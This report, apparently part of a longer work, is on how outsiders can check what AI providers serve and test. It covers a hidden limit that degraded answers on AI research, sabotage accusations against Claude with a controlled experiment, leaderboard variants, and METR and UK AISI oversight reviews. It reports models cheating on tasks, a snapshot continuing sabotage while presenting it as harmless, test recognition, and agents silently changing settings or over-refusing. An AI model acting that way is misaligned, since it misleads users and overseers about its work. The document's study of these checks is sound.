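Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and offered Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners. It described both models in a 319-page system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards.

One paragraph of the card dealt with requests for help in building the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (software for the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original wording. Fable 5 would answer such requests less effectively, no other model would take over, and the user would not be told. Anthropic named three methods as examples:

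- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. The provider's software might add an instruction to keep the answer general. The user sees only the original question and the reply.
- Steering vectors change the model's calculations while it is answering. At each step, the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, *h*. Researchers can find another list, *v*, that corresponds to a trait such as caution, often by comparing the model's numbers for cautious and incautious texts. Replacing *h* with *h* + α*v* pushes the answer toward that trait, and a larger α pushes harder.
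- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones alone. In one common form, a table of 10,000 × 10,000 weights stays fixed, and the provider trains two thin tables of 10,000 × 8 and 8 × 10,000, whose product it adds to the large one. That means training 160,000 numbers instead of 100 million. The provider can switch the addition on for some requests and off for others.

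With any of these methods, the API could still truthfully report that Fable 5 had answered. The first two don't change the weights, so even proof that the server held the right weights would not rule them out.

### Who was affected and what they could see

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. This concentration suggests that the limit could matter a lot to a few customers. If those organizations had sent 0.1% of all traffic, the limit would have affected about 30% of their requests (0.03 / 0.1). The real share was probably lower, because companies that build language models are likely to be heavy users, but it could still have been high for a research group that studies only how to train such models.

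Fable's other new safeguards were visible to users. Classifiers, programs that sort requests by topic, flagged requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on another's answers). An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests instead, and the user received a notice. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such fallback.

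Anthropic disclosed the hidden limit in the card but not in its launch post. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, written at the launch, lists only the three areas with visible fallback. Willison credits another blogger, Jonathon Ready, with drawing attention to the paragraph in the card.

No one could have recognized the limit from a single poor answer, and researchers had no unrestricted copy of the model for comparison. The closest substitute was Mythos 5, which few people could use. Random test questions would almost never have triggered a limit that affected 3 requests in 10,000. Outsiders learned about the limit because Anthropic disclosed it, and there is no sign that anyone detected it in Fable's answers.

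### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' case

Anthropic gave separate reasons for limiting these answers and for hiding the limit. Its revised *System Card* (2026) explains why it limited them. The company worried that Claude would speed up other developers, who might build systems as risky as Anthropic's with weaker safeguards. It said it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, but an automatic limit would also work on people willing to break the terms.

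In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said it hid the safeguard so that it could release the model quickly. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a blocked request until it gets through, so the classifier has to recognize many versions of the same request, and building one that robust takes time. Users can't easily tell when a hidden safeguard has flagged their request, so Anthropic could aim it at a narrower set of requests, with very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake).

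Meta gave a similar reason for withholding details of its emergency feed changes in 2020. But in both cases, honest researchers need the same feedback as people trying to get around the rules. A user who received a weakened answer by mistake would have had no reason to complain, so Anthropic would have heard little about its false positives. This made it hard for anyone, including Anthropic, to correct its estimate that there would be very few.

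*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several critics, who objected to different things. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion" and called the company's policy anti-science and anti-safety. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its own best model for the research it was restricting elsewhere. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior.

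One example of Lambert's worry about safety is a researcher who trains small models to study how deception arises. That researcher needs help with training pipelines, as a competitor would, so a classifier could easily confuse the two. The limit could also have misled people testing Fable itself. An evaluator measuring how much the model speeds up AI development would have measured the weakened version, and might have concluded that the underlying model was less capable than it was.

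*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using Fable to develop frontier models, even if some of those reasons were commercial. But it calls the hidden method a serious mistake.

The card contained a reason to avoid secrecy. Anthropic's assessment of risks from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 included the possibility that a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developer did not intend, might undermine research at other AI companies. Outsiders watching for this would look for unexplained bad answers on AI research. If the provider also deliberately produces such answers without marking them, outsiders can no longer tell whether a bad answer results from the provider's policy or from a malfunction.

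### The reversal and the rewritten card

Anthropic announced the reversal on June 10, the day after the launch. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, like those about cybersecurity and biology. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction. The reversal addressed the objection to secrecy, but not Howard's objection that the company was keeping a research tool for itself.

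The spokesperson warned that once the limits were visible, users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. In the revised card, Anthropic (2026) explains that it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. It did not estimate how many harmless requests the new classifier would catch. But a visible false positive does less damage to research than a hidden one, because the researcher knows which result to discard and can report the error.

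How users are notified depends on how they access the model. In Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers automatically and the user learns which one. The standard API blocks the request by default and returns a category for the refusal. Developers can opt in to automatic fallback, which is recorded in the response.

A researcher can test the visible safeguard with a positive control, by sending a request that it should catch and checking for the notice. If the notice appears, the visible safeguard is on, but a hidden one could still remain because it would leave no sign in the response.

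Anthropic then replaced the paragraph in the card. In a changelog entry dated June 11, Anthropic acknowledges that a previous version described the initial safeguards. The entry lists the changed sections but omits the old wording, the three methods and the 0.03% estimate. Readers can still find these because Willison and others quoted them. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, for example, names the three methods.

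On June 25, Anthropic changed the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low", to match a later section. The card's cover is still dated June 9. At least three versions share that date, so a researcher who cites "the June 9 system card" could mean any of them. The changelog makes these changes much easier to trace than Facebook's updates to its link-sharing dataset, but researchers still need a saved copy to check exactly what a provider had promised on a given day.

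Anthropic described the visible safeguards as "rolling out" that week but didn't give the hour when the hidden ones stopped, so anyone who tested Fable 5 on AI development in its first days can't be sure which version of the safeguard was in place.

### Which model earned the score

With visible fallback, users can see that another model answered, but benchmark scores are harder to interpret because one test can now include answers from several models. According to the revised card, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers do not trigger and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do.

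Suppose Fable 5 would answer 80% of a test's questions correctly without safeguards and Opus 4.8 would answer 60%. Suppose also that the classifiers flag 10% of the questions, and that these are about as hard as the rest. Independent testers could then publish three different scores under the name Fable 5.

| What happens to flagged questions | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 answers them | 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% | 78% |
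| The API blocks them, and the tester counts them as wrong | 0.9 × 80% | 72% |
| The API blocks them, and the tester leaves them out | 80% of the remaining questions | 80% |

All of these scores are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures what a user of the app gets. The third comes closest to measuring the ability of Fable's weights, though it covers only the questions that the classifiers allowed. Readers can't compare a tester's score with anyone else's unless the tester reports how many questions were flagged.

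In its June 11 changelog, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" in figures for the FrontierCode, CursorBench and AutomationBench benchmarks. Outsiders could not easily have caught such a mistake, since most had no access to Mythos 5.

The problem has continued with Fable 5.2, released in November. In the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most scores come from models with their safeguards on. But the cybersecurity and protein design scores in the Fable 5.2 column come from Mythos 5.2, including 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic labels these entries, so the substitution is not hidden, but a member of the public who tries to reproduce them with Fable 5.2 may get answers from an older model.

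In most Claude apps, the replacement model also depends on the topic, with cybersecurity requests going to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. A broad science or coding test of "Fable 5.2" can therefore include answers from three models. Testers can identify which model gave each answer by saving the fallback record for each question, which they could not have done under the hidden limit.

### A limit trained into Fable 5.2

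In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on November 9, 2026, Anthropic announced a new kind of limit on AI research (quoted in Breunig, 2026, *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*). During training, the company had held back the model's progress in skills that could most directly speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models and optimizing kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. In those areas, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 perform at about the level of Opus 5.5, a cheaper model in the same family.

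| | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5 after the reversal | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Weaken the answer | Block the request or pass it to Opus 4.8 | Hold back certain skills during training |
| Requests affected | Flagged requests | Flagged requests | Any request that needs those skills |
| Disclosure | System card only, no notice with the answer | Notice or refusal reason each time | Launch post, no notice with the answer |

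Anthropic also stated that it does not alter these abilities while the model is serving users. Fable 5.2 does visibly fall back to Opus 5 for a small set of AI development topics, such as writing kernels for certain unusual chips.

Anthropic limited Fable 5.2's skills during training, for every user, and announced this at launch, so the limit is not a silent alteration in the sense used here. It is also easier to study than the limit in Fable 5 because it does not depend on whether a classifier flags a request. A researcher can give Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same kernel problems and see whether they perform about equally well.

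Anthropic says the training did not affect related abilities, such as ordinary coding and traditional machine-learning research. This is harder to check because it would require a copy of Fable 5.2 trained without the limit, which outsiders don't have. Mythos 5.2 can't serve as the reference because it is the same underlying model. Outsiders must also take Anthropic's word that nothing changes at serving time, and the company had hidden such changes from users five months earlier.

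### The accusations in November

On November 24, Pietro Schirano, chief executive of the design company MagicPath and a former Anthropic employee, wrote on X that Claude models would try to sabotage research "at every stage". Faisal (2026), in *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research*, reports that the post drew more than 2.5 million views. Schirano also released a tool called DoNotSabotage that sends research work to other companies' models. Other developers reported scrambled data, the wrong code being run, and refusals of jobs that other models accepted.

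Two days later, a developer who posts as Astropulse claimed to have reproduced the problem. The post compared a training run built with Claude, at 24,000 steps, with one built with Google's Gemini Neon, at 4,000. The comparison can show that one attempt went worse than the other, but not why. The difference could be due to chance or to Claude being weaker at this kind of work. Such a weakness would not by itself show sabotage, since Anthropic had openly limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills. Breunig notes that Fable 5.2 scores below a competing model, GLM-5.3, on benchmarks of AI development.

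Anthropic denied that it had trained Claude to sabotage anyone's work. The company noted that it had removed the hidden safeguards in June, and it attributed some of the recent reports to overcaution by the model (Levytam, 2026, *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*). This is plausible, but outsiders can't verify it, just as they couldn't have verified that the June limit affected only 0.03% of traffic.

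The old system card added to the confusion. Faisal describes a widely shared post quoting system-card excerpts about limits invisible to the user, and calls the excerpts unverified. They closely match the paragraph from June, which was genuine but no longer in force. Readers could have wrongly concluded that the hidden limit still applied or, if they checked Anthropic's current copy of the card and found the revised version, that the quotation was fake.

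Some complaints were about something else. Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, first objected that Claude had interrupted his research on set theory. He later clarified that he was criticizing Anthropic's measures against distillation.

Breunig offers a more ordinary explanation for many of the reports, which is that coding agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) now make many decisions without asking. In his own experiments, a passing remark could lead Claude to change several settings before the next run without mentioning it. He had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models, and even with models whose safeguards had been removed. Written instructions to change one thing at a time largely fixed the problem. That would be surprising if the model were trying to ruin the experiment, though one developer's experience can't explain everyone else's. By November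 27, Breunig had not seen anyone publish a full record of a sabotaged session or an experiment that others could repeat.

### Why a model's confession proves little

Frustrated users often ask the model why it did something, and sometimes it admits to sabotage. Such an admission is weak evidence because, as Breunig observes, a model will almost always apologize after a long and disappointing session, even for a good decision. Readers can test this by pretending to be angry about work the model did well.

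The model produces its explanation as it does any other answer, by predicting text that fits the conversation. It has no access to the provider's server logs, and if the provider had applied a steering vector or attached extra weights, nothing in the conversation would record that. A user's accusation does appear in the conversation, and the model can easily continue by agreeing with it.

A confession can also come from text the model has read. When Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.2 about its welfare, some answers repeated wording from the internet almost exactly. News stories about "secret sabotage" in Claude have been online since June, so a model that has seen them, in training or through a web search, could repeat them to explain its own behavior.

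A denial is no better as evidence, for the same reasons. Asking can still help if the answer leads to something a person can check. Breunig recommends it because the answer may point to a stray instruction hundreds of lines earlier, which the user can then find and remove before running the task again.

### An experiment on what Claude is told

*Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?*, which Xinya Du published in late November 2026, is the most careful public test of the claims. Du kept the model and the task the same and changed only what the model was told about its code. In the plain condition, it received just the task. The second condition added that the code would become training data for a new language model, and the third also added that no human would review the result. If Claude was holding back on AI development, its work should have been worse when it was told the code's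 purpose.

The model was Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. On the main benchmark, KernelBench, it had to rewrite parts of machine-learning programs as faster kernels. A session passed only if the new kernel compiled, gave correct results on fresh random inputs and ran faster than the original. Zafar (2026), in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*, stresses that the grading did not use the model's own reports of success.

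The first run reported in KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026) seemed to support the accusations. Across eight network designs, Claude passed 92% of the time on the plain task and 69% when it was told that the code was unreviewed training data, a relative drop of 25%.

But Du had limited every session to 20 minutes. Only 5% of the plain sessions reached that limit, compared with 39% of those in the third condition. Timeouts rose by 34 percentage points while the pass rate fell by 23, so unfinished work could account for the whole drop. But it may not explain all of it, since five of seven interrupted sessions that had saved a kernel still passed. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic also noted that the time limit affected the conditions unevenly. Zafar advises recording an unfinished check as "don't know" rather than as a success or failure, which would have exposed the problem immediately.

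Du then repeated the experiment on 36 other designs. The gap shrank to 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% worse to 11% better. That range includes no difference, so the result is not statistically significant. It also just reaches the original 25% drop, so the rerun alone did not rule out a real effect. Oddly, Claude did worse when told only about the training data than when also told that nobody would check, even though the lack of checking should have given a saboteur more opportunity.

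Du later expanded the study to 855 sessions, and the new results suggest that the time limit was the main cause. With 60 minutes, Zafar reports, about nine in ten kernels passed under every description. The expanded study also added a condition in which a senior engineer would review every line and sign off by name.

The second task was to find one bug that Du had planted in nanoGPT, a small program for training language models. Du then ran each repaired program for 2,500 training steps and checked whether it learned as well as the original. Claude fixed the bug in all 162 sessions. If each session had independently had a 1.8% chance of failure, the chance of seeing no failures would have been about 5%. But this was a single, fairly easy test that every session passed, so it was unlikely to reveal a small decline in quality.

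The one difference in Claude's behavior was that it took 22% more turns on the kernels and ran 25% longer when told that no one would review the code. Du thinks it may have spent more time checking its work, and points out that a model holding back would be expected to do less. The sessions with a human reviewer fit this explanation because they were slightly shorter than the plain ones, although that difference was not significant.

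However, the extra work is not strong evidence of good intentions, because a model could also hinder a competitor by working slowly, and customers pay for the additional turns. The pass rates are better evidence because they show that Claude's kernels were no worse once it had enough time.

### What the experiment could not detect

Every version of Du's tasks was recognizably about machine learning. If Claude, or a filter on Anthropic's servers, weakened all machine learning work, it would have affected the plain condition too, and the comparison would not have revealed it. The high pass rates make this unlikely for these tasks, but they can't show how much better an unrestricted model would have done.

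KIberblick mentions a suggestion from the forum Hacker News to give Claude a coding task unrelated to AI and tell it that nobody will review the code. If Claude still takes more turns, the cause is probably the lack of review rather than the subject. Running the same tasks on other companies' models would show whether the behavior is specific to Claude.

The first kernel run also had a flaw. The grading script, which was the same in every condition, contained comments about the study's purpose. A model that read them could have inferred that it was in a sabotage test and behaved differently.

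Most importantly, Du tested Opus 5.5, not Fable 5.2, the model whose research skills Anthropic had openly limited. Running the same kernel tasks on Fable 5.2 would be a good check on that announcement. If Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of Opus 5.5, as Anthropic says, it should also pass roughly nine times in ten with a 60-minute limit. A much lower rate would mean the company's description was incomplete, though researchers would still have to find out whether the cause was training, a fallback or something Anthropic had not disclosed.

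## When outside testers get a version other than the released model

In April 2025, a public leaderboard ranked a version of a Llama model that differed from the one Meta released. Users noticed within days, partly because Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models.

### Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard

LMArena is a website where visitors ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores. A model that leads another by *d* points is expected to win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

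When Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025, it announced that Maverick, one of the new models, had scored 1,417 on the LMArena leaderboard, which put it in second place. The announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", but many readers took it as the score of the model they could download. Users who ran the downloaded model noticed that the leaderboard version wrote much longer answers, full of emojis. LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd.

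Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants and that this one was optimized for chat. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena also updated its policies and published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge the answers for themselves. Meta denied a separate rumor that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. The difference in rank does not support that rumor, since a chattier style can win votes without such training.

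Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that LMArena had let a few companies test several variants privately and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. If 27 equally good variants each get a score with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes on the chosen variant would remove this inflation, but not the advantage of having found the style that voters like most, which may be no better for other purposes.

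LMArena disputed the paper's conclusions. It argued that submitting more variants is not unfair to competitors, and that testing before release helps developers learn what people prefer. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

### Why safety testers get unreleased versions

Safety testers also receive versions that the public never gets, often for good reasons. A company that wants outside results before a release has to share the model while it may still be changing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also received "helpful-only" versions, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

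Suppose a tester asks 50 questions about making a dangerous pathogen. The finished model refuses 45 and answers 5 correctly, while a helpful-only version answers 40 correctly. The first result shows what an ordinary user would get, but the second is closer to what a thief could get from stolen weights. The company needs the second result to decide how carefully to guard the weights, because testing only the finished model would make them look much less dangerous than they are.

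In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic says that external evaluators tested different iterations of the model. Some tested versions with harmlessness training, some tested versions without it, and some tested both. Anthropic's summary of that testing does not compare results between the two types of version. Its own evaluations used the final snapshots unless otherwise stated, and it also tracked trends across several earlier snapshots.

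Training a model to refuse may also change how well it does other things, so testers who have both versions could compare them on the same few hundred harmless problems in biology and programming. If the scores are close, the helpful-only version is probably a fair guide to what the released weights can do. If they differ, readers need to know by how much before they apply a result from one version to the other.

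METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI models could cause catastrophic harm, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied both the final snapshot and a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw reasoning text.

### How much of the reasoning testers can read

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a provider can hide that text from users and testers. Reading it can greatly change a test result. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases where the model had cheated on its tasks.

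METR estimated the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted detected cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either estimate reliable, but a tester who missed the cheating could have published one more than 20 times as high.

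Testers can sometimes see more of one company's models than of another's. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Each model played a research assistant at an AI company and had opportunities to do safety research badly on purpose. The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four, but they reached that conclusion for GPT-5 without seeing its full reasoning, which they could read for the three Claude models.

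A model's reasoning can reveal sabotage that a tester would otherwise have to find in the work itself. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, UK AISI later gave models unfinished work in which sabotage had already begun and checked whether they continued it. A pre-release snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time. When the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and the snapshot continued the sabotage, it reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

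Souly and colleagues tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, but that snapshot became unavailable, so they used the released model for one comparison. The two versions had given very similar results on other measures of how well a model recognizes a test, so the researchers expected the released model to be representative. Those results are good evidence about test recognition, but they don't show that the two versions were equally likely to sabotage research.

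Even the right version may behave differently in a test than in use, since a model that recognizes a test might behave better. To simulate how Anthropic's staff use Claude Code, the institute's researchers intercepted the tool's requests to the API and built an imitation. On ordinary tasks, the best model could tell the imitation from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But every model in that comparison still found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real use.

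### What METR saw behind Anthropic's redactions

When a company can't publish its evidence, it can show the evidence to a reviewer who tells the public whether the published version is fair. Anthropic has done this with its sabotage risk reports, which assess whether its models might contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR read the redacted and unredacted versions of the risk report, an unredacted draft of Anthropic's internal review, and sample data from tests of the model's behavior. The redacted passages concerned how Anthropic filters data and trains its models, how the models differ from one another, and the state of its internal research. METR confirmed that the public version marked every redaction in place, so readers could see where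 text was missing.

METR judged the redactions reasonable because the details could have helped competitors. It considered only one group of redactions material to its conclusions, which covered estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for Opus 4 and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with METR. METR could not directly verify the computing estimates. It could confirm that the public report fairly represented the private one, but much of the private report was Anthropic's own account.

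Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 had five redactions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found that one of those four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and would have added "operational security" to the reason for the fifth. It thought that publishing the passages would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though part of one passage could have been published with little downside.

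METR judged only what Anthropic had cut from the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not assess whether each answer belonged in the public version. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic said people had checked the unscanned tasks and found them no more worrying than the rest, which largely reassured METR.

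Another answer revealed flaws in an experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The published score was probably too high. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

METR found one problem by comparing two Anthropic documents. The risk report stated that none of the 16 employees surveyed believed Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But the model's system card showed that three had first called this likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, though it did not know how much.

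METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that this section of a later Anthropic report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.

METR deserves credit for publishing that criticism, but the companies have had considerable power over what it publishes. Anthropic could veto the Opus 4.6 review entirely. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on confidential information. Wagner described Meta's election studies as "independence by permission", and the phrase would fit these arrangements too. METR reports that neither company's review changed its conclusions, and it warns readers not to treat the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as robust formal oversight.

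METR accepts model access and usage credits for this work, but no payment. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of them made in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

### Written assurances in place of proof

Reviewers can also ask a company to confirm in writing the assumptions their results depend on. METR calls this an assurance checklist and used one for GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Sato, commenting on LessWrong on METR's behalf, said the public report on GPT-5 left out some details and the specific wording of the checklist.

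METR later published a summary of OpenAI's assurances about another model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR notes there that its GPT-5 assessment had also relied on OpenAI's statements about GPT-5's expected capabilities, its training pressures, the best ways to get it to perform and its available tools. The assurances in the table cover only GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI stated |
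|---|---|
| Training did not make the test results misleading | It had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not suddenly much better at deceiving testers | The measured capabilities fitted the increase in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed |
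| OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's | It knew of nothing that directly contradicted the main results, and had shared any techniques or tools known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety work at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and required some human oversight of security-critical tasks |
| METR's forecast of future capabilities was reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about the assumptions |

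METR did not independently verify these statements and assumed they were true. Some would be hard for any outsider to test. A company could suppress a skill so thoroughly that the model would seem never to have had it. Other statements cover only what OpenAI knew, so "no known evidence" can be an honest answer even if evidence exists and nobody has looked for it.

For the 2025 review, Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of the text that testers read. The first answer may well have been sincere, but Anthropic corrected it only after METR asked for details. Anthropic then investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report.

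METR has published the questions it asked Anthropic so that other reviewers can reuse them, but it has not published the answers. It asked the company to confirm that it had not trained or modified the model to silently reduce its abilities in autonomous work or AI research. METR wrote that question months before Anthropic disclosed the hidden limits in Fable 5. METR also asked whether the model had deliberately underperformed at any stage of training, and whether METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company.

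METR also tried to check the answers with Anthropic's employees. It asked the company to let staff read the answers, and it arranged private interviews with people who had not yet read them. By publication it had interviewed only one person, who reported nothing substantially inconsistent with the checklist.

One interview is a weak test. If 30% of suitable employees would know that an answer was false and say so, one interview would have a 30% chance of exposing it, while five interviews with independently chosen employees would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵). A fact known to only two or three people could still be missed.

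Reviewers can see more if they work inside the company. Charnock and colleagues describe two visits in 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These reviewers still could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

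The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting reviewers with employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues recommend that these reviewers work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control. The company could redact sensitive information, but the reviewers would tell readers whether a redaction affected the conclusions. These terms would give the public more than METR's earlier contracts guaranteed.

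### Where a fine-tuning service can change the job

A company that offers fine-tuning can change the result at several points between the researcher's upload and the finished model's answers.

| Stage | What the provider could do | What the researcher might see |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Reject the file or remove some examples | An error message, or a lower count of training tokens |
| Training | Add its own examples or change the training method | Some settings and a record of the model's errors during training |
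| Release check | Block the finished model or train it further | An entry in the job's log |
| Use | Add instructions, or screen questions and answers | Refusals or missing answers |

When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it announced that it would screen training data with its moderation tool and a system based on GPT-4. OpenAI also reports the number of trained tokens, but this counts billable tokens, so it could leave out examples that a provider added without charging for them.

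Fraser and colleagues got a safer model from OpenAI's service, possibly because the company added examples of refusals during training or because a filter blocked some answers afterward. Either could produce the same safety score.

### A harmless test of a fine-tuning service

A positive control can at least show whether ordinary examples reach the model unchanged. The researcher trains the model in a harmless habit that a program can count, such as ending some answers with "Now put the kettle on." The untrained model should almost never do this, and the researcher can confirm that before starting.

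The training file could contain 600 questions and answers about cooking and 600 about storing cleaning products safely. All the answers are harmless, but a provider's filters are more likely to react to the second topic. In each topic, 360 answers (60%) end with the sentence. If the model learns the pattern accurately, it should use the sentence in about 60% of its answers to new questions on either topic.

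The researcher should set the temperature to 1, so that the model samples each word according to its probability. At a temperature of 0, a model that had learned the 60% pattern perfectly might use the sentence every time. With 400 new questions on each topic, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points.

Changes to the cleaning-product examples would alter the expected rate in different ways:

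| What the provider does | Examples with the sentence | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them alone | 360 of 600 | 60% |
| Adds 300 without the sentence | 360 of 900 | 40% |
| Removes half of those with the sentence | 180 of 420 | 43% |
| Removes half of all examples at random | 180 of 300 | 60% |

If every answer had ended with the sentence, removing half of them would have left the rate at 100%. The 60% design can detect the removal of half the answers that end with the sentence, but it can't detect the removal of answers at random. It also can't easily distinguish adding 300 examples from removing 180.

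The researcher should then train an open-weight model on the same file, on their own computers. If that model does not learn the habit, the file or the training settings may be at fault. If it uses the sentence less often for cleaning products than for cooking, the topic may make the habit harder to learn. The researcher can also add 300 plain examples to the open model's training file and measure how far the rate falls. The habit may spread between topics, so the simple fractions in the table are only a starting point.

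The two models will probably learn at different speeds, so a difference in their overall scores proves little. The gap between each model's scores on the two topics is more informative. If the open model scores 59% on cooking and 58% on cleaning products, while the company's model scores 58% and 39%, something in the company's service probably treats the topics differently. If the company's model instead scores 45% on both, weaker training would be a simpler explanation. Testers should run each training job several times, because runs on the same file can give different results.

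Screening at the last stage would usually look different from altered training, because a filter that blocks whole answers produces refusals or gaps, while altered training produces complete answers without the sentence. However, a filter that rewrites answers could remove the sentence and look like altered training.

A normal result would show only that the service handles these two topics as expected. It can't reveal what happens to material the researcher did not include, such as examples the provider considers harmful, just as a check of TikTok's API that includes no advertisements can't reveal what happens to advertisements. Still, a normal result would have let Fraser and colleagues rule out that OpenAI's service had simply failed to learn from uploaded examples, and concentrate on what the company might have added to the training or blocked afterward.

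## Statistical tests of which model an API is serving

Many companies host open-weight models such as Meta's Llama for customers who lack the hardware. These models are the easiest to check because a tester can run the weights as a reference, though this can be expensive. According to Sina's *你花钱买的AI模型，真的是你以为的那个模型吗* (2026), the minimum in the official guide for Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, is 16 top-end graphics chips.

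A hosting company can save money by serving a smaller model or by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision. Answers may also change for harmless technical reasons, so a useful test has to detect substitutions without flagging honest companies.

### Comparing two sets of answers

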